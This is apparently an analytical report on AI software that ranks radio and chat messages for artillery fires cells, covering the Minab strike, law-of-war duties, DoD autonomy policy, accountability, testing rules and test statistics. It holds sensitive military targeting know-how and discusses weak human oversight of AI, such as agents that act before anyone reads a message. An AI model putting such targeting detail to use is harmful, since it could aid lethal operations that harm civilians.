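It is still unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the school. The building was on a US target list, and officials told The Washington Post that an intelligence error on the list was the likely cause of the strike (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarizes a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human error, not AI.

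Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but rapidly turned it into decisions, leaving fewer chances to check it. The general concern is reasonable because a faster process leaves less time to discover existing errors. But applying it to Minab requires evidence that AI processed this target, and the reported preliminary findings concern the data rather than the use of AI.

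On September 16, 2026, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to have been the hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, with five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. They were outside experts and advocates, so their testimony is better evidence about oversight in general than about what happened inside Central Command.

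Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, who led Central Command when it released the Kunduz investigation, favors using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can. The Minab strike partly supports both views. If the press accounts are right, people approved the strike despite warnings, so human approval wasn't a sufficient safeguard, and a good search of the available data would have found a school.

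Triage software could have flagged the analyst's note, but only if it had access to the system that held the note and compared the note with each proposed target. This is like linking a patrol's position report to a later call for fire, but across years instead of minutes. Maven may have made such links easier. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it brought together work that staff had done in "eight or nine systems", according to ABC 17 News. But software that discards expired messages, which makes sense for radar detections, would have deleted the note.

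Ranking would probably not have helped with the database warnings, because they had already reached senior commanders. The same warning may also have covered too many targets to be much help in assessing any one of them. If 600 of 1,000 targets were labelled "out of date" and one of those was a school, the label would have narrowed the search for it only from 1,000 sites to 600. A more useful alert would combine the age of the data with a sign of change, such as a new wall in a recent image.

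### How often does this happen?

These cases can't show how often warnings are lost. Investigators looked into them because many civilians died. If a drone crew reports children and the commander holds fire, there is usually nothing to investigate, and the public never hears of it. Three failures could come from 30 serious warnings or from 30,000, a failure rate of 10% or 0.01%.

The number of failures is also uncertain. At the May hearing, Cooper said that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 incidents of civilian harm in Iran reported in a newspaper article, and that only Minab matched a US strike. A weekend is a short time to examine 39 incidents. MSF could document its calls and publicly challenge the military's account, but villagers without an international organization supporting them may find it much harder to get any investigation.

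Investigators also know from the start which message mattered. The staff on duty in Uruzgan had to judge a sighting of two children without knowing that the vehicles were full of civilians. To estimate how often an automatic alert for children would be a false alarm, an army would need to know how many similar sightings turned out to be wrong, and accounts of a single strike don't include that number.

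Even basic facts may be missing for strikes that involve AI. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US military said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Without a record of what the software ranked and what each person saw, investigators can't tell whether the software ranked a warning too low, flagged one that somebody dismissed, or never received one.

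## What do the law and military policy require of the humans involved?

The law of war places duties on people and states, not on software. People therefore remain answerable for a warning that nobody read, even if software does most of the sorting in a fires cell. Treaties, policy documents and legal commentary set out these duties, but there are no public court rulings on a strike in which software ranked a warning too low, so applying the duties to ranking software involves some inference.

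### The duties in an attack

Ezekannagha, the artillery officer behind the earlier radar scenario, is also training as a lawyer. The second part of Ezekannagha's analysis for the Lieber Institute applies the Pentagon's Law of War Manual to AI in counterfire. Four of the manual's rules matter most:

- Forces may attack military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects (distinction).
- They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality).
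- They must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, which include verifying the target.
- They must assess the information available to them in good faith.

Enemy artillery is always a military objective, so counterfire usually satisfies the first rule. But guns move. A howitzer that fired from beside a school may have left two minutes later, and a shell aimed at its old position would then hit only the school. Software can help by showing later information next to the radar detection. According to the Lieber Institute, the Army's TITAN ground station can combine a detection with other intelligence in a single recommendation. But if triage software scores "guns firing" high and "vehicles leaving" low, staff will see the reason to shoot long before they see that the guns may have left.

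The manual's examples of precautions include checking no-strike lists, judging how reliable the information is, looking at the target with a drone or other sensor, and reviewing approved targets when new information arrives. Forces have to take a precaution only if it is feasible, which depends partly on how much time they have. They can lawfully make fewer checks when an enemy launcher is about to drive away than when they plan a strike over several days.

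A tool that saves time can help staff meet the legal standard, but it can also raise that standard. If sorting takes 30 seconds less and a drone is already overhead, checking its video may become feasible. Ezekannagha argues that using AI can be a feasible precaution, and that the law expects more of a commander who has better information.

On proportionality, Ezekannagha sees the greatest legal risk when a commander accepts a recommendation as though someone had already weighed the civilian harm. A high triage ranking could easily give that impression. Under the invented scoring rule described earlier, a request could score 100 points even with a bus full of civilians beside the target.

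Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, considers the duty binding on every state as customary law.

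Ranking software could be very useful if it compared each new message with the missions already under way. Nobody can recall a shell in flight, but an artillery mission often involves many rounds, and a prompt warning can stop the remaining rounds. Software that ranks only new requests for fire would not help with this duty, and it could do harm by placing a report of civilians below requests for missions that have not begun.

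### Is an unread message "available"?

The good-faith rule protects commanders from hindsight by judging them on the information available when they decided. It isn't clear whether that includes a message ranked 40th. An officer with two minutes to decide could not have read that far, but the message was in the command post's system, and a search for the target's grid would have found it.

Ezekannagha's view is closer to the second. The rule implies a duty to consider relevant information that is "accessible and operationally useable", and commanders must become familiar with how their AI systems work. Ezekannagha leaves open whether a commander who fails to understand or use a system built to reduce uncertainty could breach the rule.

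The answer probably depends on what the staff knew about the tool. Suppose their daily sample of low-ranked messages shows that the software regularly ranks reports of civilians too low when the radio is noisy. A commander who keeps using it unchanged would have a much harder time arguing good faith than one who had no sign of a problem. This could give an army a reason not to take samples, but the duty to take precautions also applies to planning, so a headquarters that never checks its software might also be failing in that duty.

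Many of the worst triage errors fall outside these rules, which protect civilians and others who are not fighting. The rules don't protect soldiers from their own side's shells or oblige an army to answer a call for help, so the patrol near the target and the ambushed truck driver have to rely on military orders, safety rules and policy.

### Does the US directive cover software that only ranks?

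The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The department must design both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

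A fires cell's software is probably outside the directive, although the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions that resemble triage, such as "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets". The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It uses the department's dictionary definition of that term, which includes a weapon's related equipment, services and personnel as far as the weapon needs them to be self-sufficient. A fires cell's software serves many weapons, and a howitzer can fire without it. The table applies the definitions to three arrangements.

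| Arrangement | Likely status | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-post software ranks messages, and people choose each target | Not a weapon system | The directive doesn't apply |
| A launcher's own fire-control software ranks targets that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Rules on testing, training and displays apply |
| Software sends top-ranked detections to a launcher, which fires without anyone choosing the target | Autonomous | Three senior officials must also approve it before development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies |

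These readings of the text are not official rulings. The quickfire channels described earlier are fairly close to the third arrangement, but a crew still decides whether to fire.

For weapon systems, in the second row, the technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and the display must show operators the system's status. These requirements do not apply to software in the first row, even if it ranks the same targets. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, refer to all its AI capabilities but are much more general.

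Even for covered systems, the directive focuses on "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. That would include shelling a friendly patrol, but not leaving troops without artillery because their call was at the bottom of a queue.

The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on September 3, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

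Congress has considered filling the gap. A House plan would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that ranks calls for fire seems to fit that description, whether or not it is part of a weapon.

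Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill has more detailed requirements. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Recording near misses could be especially useful for triage, because most buried warnings probably lead to no strike and no investigation. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

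### How much human judgment is enough?

The directive doesn't define "appropriate" judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it also doesn't establish who decides what is appropriate. The US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in a 2016 statement, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates (described in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). That is reasonable, since a system that intercepts incoming rockets leaves much less time than a planned strike. But a standard that varies with the setting makes it hard to show that any particular level is too low.

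Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's earlier *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive didn't require a human in the loop or use that phrase. The 2023 version doesn't use the phrase either, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass the senior review.

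The UK government calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, treats the allies' different wordings as resting on the same law. The ICRC wants firmer limits, and since 2021 it has called for new international rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. It also argues that AI should support human decisions in war, not replace them.

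All three positions on autonomous weapons concern the decision to attack, not the ranking that comes before it. Ezekannagha's discussion of fire commands suggests a more useful test, which is whether operators can change a command that the system generates. If they can't, the system is effectively making the legal judgment, even when a person formally authorizes the command. The same reasoning applies to a queue that staff can't reorder or search.

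Supporters of AI in targeting argue that faster processing can leave people more time for judgment. Ezekannagha agrees, but cautiously, because a clearer picture doesn't keep the enemy in place any longer. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that automation bias and short decision windows turn human supervision into "rubber-stamping".

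Either can happen, depending on how the commander uses the time. Suppose a fires cell handles 20 requests an hour and spends two minutes on each, including 30 seconds of sorting. Software that does the sorting would save ten minutes an hour. The staff could check each request for 30 seconds longer or handle six more requests with no extra checking. In a battle, the pressure to take more requests will be strong, and sometimes justified, because troops may be waiting for help. Setting a maximum rate in advance, as suggested earlier, would keep some of the time for checking.

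### Who is responsible when a message is buried?

Suppose Granite 21, the invented observer, sends a second message reporting that a bus full of civilians has stopped beside the mortars. The software treats the message as an update to a known target and ranks it 40th. An officer approves the original request without seeing the update, and the shells kill people on the bus.

**The developer** has no role in verifying the target, so its responsibility mostly concerns contract and product safety. American law may shield it even there. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the US Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If courts applied that rule to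 triage software, a developer that knew its product tended to bury updates could lose this protection by not telling the Army.

**The officer who sets the priorities** may have made the mistake weeks earlier, for example by approving a form with no field for civilians. Ezekannagha recommends that units specify who may approve changes to no-strike lists and to the settings for estimating civilian harm. Ezekannagha also recommends that they name someone at each level of command to manage the system, so that the job doesn't gradually pass to a contractor. Investigators would then know who made the decision.

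The operator is the easiest person to blame. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". But the officer who approved the strike acted on the information on the screen. War-crimes prosecutors generally have to prove intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness, and the fact that an officer did not read a message is poor evidence of any of these.

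**The commander** has the broadest duty. Under the manual, judgments such as proportionality belong to the commander, but subordinates may make them unless the commander directs otherwise. The Lieber Institute analysis warns against delegating them to whoever is running the system, regardless of their qualifications. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. This doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime.

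Quite possibly, therefore, no individual would be guilty of a crime in the bus example. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it considered the strike unintentional. The state would still be responsible if its forces broke the law. Ezekannagha warns that units that let these safeguards lapse risk "systemic noncompliance", even if each commander acts in good faith.

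The people with the most power to prevent such a death are those who choose the software, approve its settings and decide how often staff check the bottom of the queue. They may work several levels above the officer who approves the strike. An investigation that starts with that officer could easily stop before it reaches them, unless the system has kept a history of its settings.

### Can a company limit how the military uses its model?

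Companies can also try to set limits through contracts. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic allowed national security work but prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). When Anthropic refused to drop these terms, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed.

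On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision exposes businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

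Anthropic's terms would probably not have stopped Claude from ranking messages for people who then chose the targets, but the dispute still matters for triage because it affects who controls the model. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can, without federal approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that forces depend on. A fires cell has good reason to want this, because an update installed overnight could change which messages rank highest.

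The drawback is that a developer may know more than its customer about where a model fails. A company can still warn the Pentagon that its model is unfit for noisy radio traffic, but it risks losing the business if it insists on a contractual limit. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless a temporary waiver applies. This leaves the government to set most limits. For ranking software, "any lawful use" is a loose standard, because the law of war requires only feasible precautions and the directive probably doesn't apply.

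### Agents that do more than rank

An AI agent carries out a series of steps toward a goal with little or no human direction along the way. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), published in June, reported on a targeting tool of this kind and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Scale AI has a broader vision of agents that "plan, test, and execute" multistep actions. According to Just Security, it is unclear where these agents would fall under the directive.

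A triage agent could gradually take on more of the fires cell's work. After reading Granite 21's call, it might send a drone to look at the mortars, ask another headquarters to clear the airspace, reserve a launcher and draft the order. A person would still approve the strike, so the system would not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But refusing the strike would mean undoing several other units' work, and the drone would already have left its earlier surveillance task. A false message could also do more damage, because the agent would act on it before anyone read it.

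CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes expanding the directive to cover the software that directs weapons. Its suggested definition of an autonomous weapon system includes any software agent capable of "selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". That definition would exclude the triage agent, because a person approves each strike. But *Defining Autonomy* also says the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include the triage agent and even software that only ranks messages. The Pentagon would have to choose between these two scopes.

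The narrower definition would limit the senior review to systems that can attack on their own. The broader one could subject thousands of ordinary command-post programs to a review designed for autonomous weapons. Separate rules for software that influences targeting, as in the House plan, seem more workable.

Such rules would need to cover what the agent leaves out. A National Defense University article argues that AI systems increasingly determine which data get priority and which options reach commanders, and that controlling this process is becoming a source of military advantage. The Senate draft's records of target selection would show why an agent proposed the mortars. To learn why nobody saw the message about the bus, investigators would also need records of the messages the agent ranked low, merged or never opened.

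## How are these systems tested and approved before use?

Before a US military service fields new software, the developer, government testers and security officials should each check it, and ordinary soldiers should then try it under realistic conditions. The Pentagon publishes its rules for these checks, and government auditors have reported on the office that oversees them. Public test results for message-triage software are lacking. The Pentagon's main manual on operational testing of AI also excludes the language models that handle free text best, which leaves a large gap in the rules.

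### From the developer to the command post

| Stage | Who does it | Question for triage software |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | The company or Army team that builds it | Does each step work on known data? |
| Government developmental tests | The program office and government testers | Does the product meet its specification? |
| Security authorization | A security official | Is it safe to connect to a military network? |
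| Operational test | An independent test agency, with ordinary soldiers as users | Can a fires cell do its job with it? |
| Legal review, for weapons | Military lawyers | Would its normal use comply with the law of war? |
| Monitoring | The program office and testers | Does it still work after release? |

These stages often overlap, and a program may repeat some of them for each new version.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is the main source of advice on developmental tests. It covers training data, synthetic data and how much testers can see of a model's workings. In a talk about the guidebook, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Jordan and Sparrow explain that guidebooks add detail on how to meet the requirements set in Pentagon instructions and manuals.

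*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental-testing office, describes the office's methods for AI as "still emerging" and says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Message triage is a good example because a six-digit grid has a million possible values, and callers can say each one in many accents over many kinds of static.

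Security authorization ends with an "authority to operate", an official's decision that a system is secure enough to run on a military network. Every NGC2 application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. These checks can find a flaw that would let an enemy in, but a secure program can still rank messages badly, for example by putting a patrol's position report 40th in the queue.

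An operational test checks whether a system is fit for use by having its ordinary users operate it under realistic conditions. Test agencies within the military services run these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office advises the defense secretary, approves the test plans for programs on an oversight list and reports to Congress each year.

These trials often find serious problems. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems that year and found four effective. Over the previous nine years, it had found 53% effective. Common problems included immature software, poor network connections and inadequate training. The office rated only 16 of 26 trials as fully adequate. Most of these systems were much larger than a triage tool, so the percentages may not apply to one, but the results show that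 products can reach this stage with faults that earlier tests missed.

Triage software may not need legal review before release. If it only ranks messages, it is probably not a weapon under Pentagon policy, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### What the manual requires of an AI test

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Its most useful rule for triage is that testers keep a set of test data to themselves, which must not contain any example from the developers' three sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers.

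Without that rule, developers could tune the software to the test, even by accident. Suppose they train a classifier on half the messages from one exercise and test it on the other half. Both halves contain the same call signs and radios, and the same few observers' voices. The classifier could score well and still fail with another division. The withheld set must therefore include examples unlike the training data. It must also allow for mistaken inputs and grow over time.

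The manual calls for measuring a model's accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the model labels correctly, precision is the share of its urgent flags that are correct, and recall is the share of urgent messages that it flags. Recall matters most for triage. Each program sets its own pass marks.

Testers must also evaluate the model together with the other software and its users, as the wrong digit in Granite 21's grid shows. If engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer, testers must account for how that affects its performance.

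The human side of the test includes response time, workload, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. In triage, the hardest such behavior to recognize is the system's failure to show a message. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration, but surveys can't reveal missed urgent messages because soldiers can't report messages they never saw.

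Separate tests cover deliberate attacks, such as corrupting the data that a model learns from or writing inputs to fool it. After release, testers must support monitoring for changes in incoming data and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. In a fires cell, a safer mode might show messages in order of arrival, with danger-close calls at the top.

### The gap for language models, and the power to waive rules

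The manual's procedures do not apply to generative AI. The Department of Defense wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and planned to update it when test methods for newer types of AI had matured.

A trained urgency classifier would therefore fall under the manual, but a large language model doing the same job would not. The exception also affects the safer design suggested earlier, in which a language model fills in a form and fixed rules rank the result. The model could enter the wrong grid reference, and the procedures written for AI wouldn't cover that step.

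Language models are still subject to operational testing under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the manual's parent policy, which covers the department's systems in general. But a program that relies on the instruction alone has no explicit duty to withhold test data from the developer or watch for changes in the model's inputs. A program can follow the manual voluntarily, and for triage it should.

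The rules are also likely to change. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E said it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. They want to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from early releases. The overhaul could fill the gap for generative AI, but it could also make the operational evaluation depend more on data that the developer collected.

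On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, that created a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a speech on the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing and authority to operate among barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports.

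Federal law requires operational testing of major programs, so the board can't waive it. The details in the manual are mostly Pentagon policy, and the board could in principle waive them, including the rule on withheld test data.

Hegseth has a point about the harm of delay. A fires cell waiting for triage software still has more messages than it can read, and some of the urgent ones will go unread. But skipping a test doesn't remove the faults it would have found. The time saved also varies greatly between tests. Replaying recorded messages through new software might take a night, while a division-level trial takes months to arrange, so waiving the replay would save almost no time.

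### Fewer independent testers

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its staff. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the office's authorized civilian posts before and after. The totals below are the sums of GAO's figures for each part of the office.

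| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which also cites GAO, gives a larger drop, from 126 posts to 30. The table shows that the testing office was back to about half its May 2025 size by January 2026, but its land warfare team had regained only one post.

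Staff told GAO that they had received more programs to oversee, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that systems might reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO reported this as a risk but did not confirm any cases. It also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and the Pentagon projected savings of $300 million, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

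The services still have their own test agencies, which run most of the trials. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, doubts that they have the clout to get problems fixed. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that DOT&E's annual report is effective because the press and Congress read it. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns on government oversight, the cuts also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in staff expertise. Testing a language model requires this kind of scarce expertise.

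DOT&E's oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the drop occurred because the office merged entries and removed programs that had finished testing. But the list also includes only 15 of the roughly 110 programs that use a fast-track process called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Defense News.

The list for September 30, 2025, includes some of the equipment that sends messages to a fires cell, such as the Q-53 counterfire radar and the TITAN ground station. It does not include NGC2, the Maven Smart System or AFATDS. NGC2 seems to qualify on cost alone, since one criterion is exceeding the dollar threshold for a major program, and the Army has requested $4 billion for it for fiscal 2027. DOT&E may have added it since. Systems that are not on the list may still be tested, but DOT&E does not approve their test plans.

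Congress can still request an independent review of a system that isn't on the list. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E sent two reports on another unlisted system, the Joint Fires Network, at the request of a Senate committee. Lawmakers could make the same request for software that ranks calls for fire.

### Approving software that changes every few weeks

The traditional process is designed for a finished product, which testers try and report on before officials decide whether to buy more. NGC2 is never finished in that sense. *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) reports that Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tests the system, expects to "onboard and offboard applications all the time". NGC2 brings together more than 40 applications, so if each changed once a month, the Army would receive more than one new version a day.

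A change in one application can also affect another. Suppose that after an update, the map software sends eight-digit grids to a triage program built to read six-digit ones. The triage program's rankings may now be wrong, even though the program hasn't changed since it was tested.

Operational testing can shrink under these conditions, as it did for an older Army program, the Command Post Computing Environment, which collects data from sensors, aviation, logistics and fires. In October 2023, the Army switched the program to frequent small releases instead of seeking another full deployment decision. It also cut back the planned operational test to concentrate on cybersecurity. DOT&E dropped the program from oversight in July 2025, saying that the tests needed for its deployment decisions were complete.

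Security checks are better adapted to constant change. The Army scans NGC2 applications continuously instead of stopping to check the whole system, which Ellis told Axios "would take forever". During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it. Quarantine is a sensible precaution, but if the application that ranked messages were quarantined, the fires cell would need another way to see its queue within seconds.

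Scanning can find many security flaws because they leave recognizable traces in code or network traffic, but testers can detect a tendency to rank frightened callers too low only by running messages through the software. The Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* gives advice on developmental tests for continuously updated programs, but an army still has to decide which updates need a new operational test. One workable scheme would be to choose the check for each update according to what the update changes.

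| Change | Check before release |
|---|---|
| A repair that shouldn't affect rankings | Replay recorded traffic and confirm that the order is identical |
| New priorities from the commander | Replay recent traffic and have an officer read the top and a sample of the bottom |
| A new speech or ranking model | Replay traffic, review large changes in rank, and test on fresh withheld messages |
| A new task, such as sending drones to look at targets | Run a new operational test with soldiers |

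The second row is easy to overlook. With a language model, staff can change the ranking by editing a sentence of guidance, without a software engineer. An approval that covered only the program's version number would not cover such a change.

Reviewing changes in rank is a form of what the manual calls differential testing, which compares two versions and treats differences as possible faults. If a new model moved 150 of 10,000 recorded messages by more than ten places, two officers could split them and, at a minute per message, read them all in 75 minutes. The method can't reveal a fault that both versions share, so the withheld messages are still necessary.

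Frequent tests also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a test lets through 5% of versions with an unacceptable miss rate, and the developer submits such a version every two weeks. The chance that at least one passes within a year is:

*1 − 0.95²⁶ = 74%*

This assumes that each test uses new messages. Reusing messages would be worse in another way, because developers would gradually learn what the test contains by seeing which versions fail.

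### Testing during exercises and real operations

Exercises test systems under conditions that a laboratory can't provide, such as tired staff, bad radios and messages that depend on one another. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, told Walker's audience that mixing exercises with experiments lets commanders identify "the things that are not working". For example, an exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026 revealed two problems that replaying recorded messages would have missed: some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets.

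GAO auditors also favor repeated testing. In a December 2025 report, they compared Pentagon policies with leading practices in product development, which include involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback. Policies for software programs reflected these practices better than most. GAO reports that the Pentagon fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

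An exercise is a poor substitute for a test. Its commander is there to train soldiers, and engineers may fix the software partway through, so earlier results no longer describe it. Urgent messages are rare, and unless someone planted them, nobody knows how many the software missed. The Army's published NGC2 results have this weakness, as described earlier. DOT&E lists differences between the tested system and the fielded one among its reasons for rating a test inadequate.

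Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend deploying decision-support tools in command centers during real operations. They expect this to build a community of experienced users and give engineers better feedback. Real traffic contains accents, jargon and enemy deception that scripted tests would miss. The proposal seems reasonable for their two examples, ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, because staff often have hours to notice a mistake. It seems less suited to a fires cell, which may have only two minutes.

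Running the software silently is a safer way to test it during real operations. It ranks live messages, but staff keep working from their existing queue and never see its output, so it can't delay anyone's call for help. Afterward, officers compare its ranking with which messages turned out to matter. This method can't show how staff would behave with the tool, so it should come before trials with users and not replace them.

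### A test plan for message triage

The manual's principles and the evidence in earlier sections suggest replaying recorded traffic to measure how well the software performs, and running sessions with working teams to measure whether it helps them.

The army would collect audio and chat from several exercises, with different units and radios, and withhold part of it from the developer. At least two experienced fires officers would independently label each message using the commander's guidance for that exercise, and a third would settle disagreements.

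Simple agreement between the officers can be misleading. Suppose each calls 100 of 1,000 messages urgent and they agree on 94% of the total. They may have both marked only 70 messages as urgent, with 30 more marked by one officer and another 30 by the other. They would then agree on just 70 of the 130 messages that either considered urgent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

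*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The officers should discuss what they mean by "urgent" before anybody tests software against their labels.

Each label also needs a start time. A patrol's position report might be routine at 14:00 but become urgent at 14:02, when a call for fire on the same grid arrives. The test should require the software to move the report up at 14:02 and should measure any delay from then.

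The main test result for the software is the share of urgent messages that it ranks too low. Testers have to define "too low" beforehand, for example as any place in the queue that staff would not reach within two minutes at the expected workload. Reporting the share of all messages ranked too low would hide the missed urgent ones, as it did in the study of online patient inquiries.

Tests should measure how long it takes for a person to see each message. An average can hide the worst cases. If staff open 19 urgent messages after one minute each and never open the twentieth, the average for opened messages is still one minute. The results should therefore include the median, the slowest 5% and the number that nobody opened. Observers should also record when the team acts, because staff can open a message without understanding it.

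### How many urgent messages are enough?

Suppose an army wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the software misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of catching all of *n* messages would be 0.99ⁿ. The test has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely:

*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1*

To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, the software must catch 299 urgent messages out of 299. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives a rough estimate of the number needed, in this case 300. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 urgent messages with no misses, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995.

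The classifier in the earlier queueing example, which caught 90% of urgent messages, would miss about 30 of the 299. But a test that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. Longer tests reject fewer of them, as the last column shows, because they can allow a few misses at the same level of confidence.

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.3% |
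|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |

The testers must choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299, find one miss and then extend the test to 473, they give the software a second chance to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

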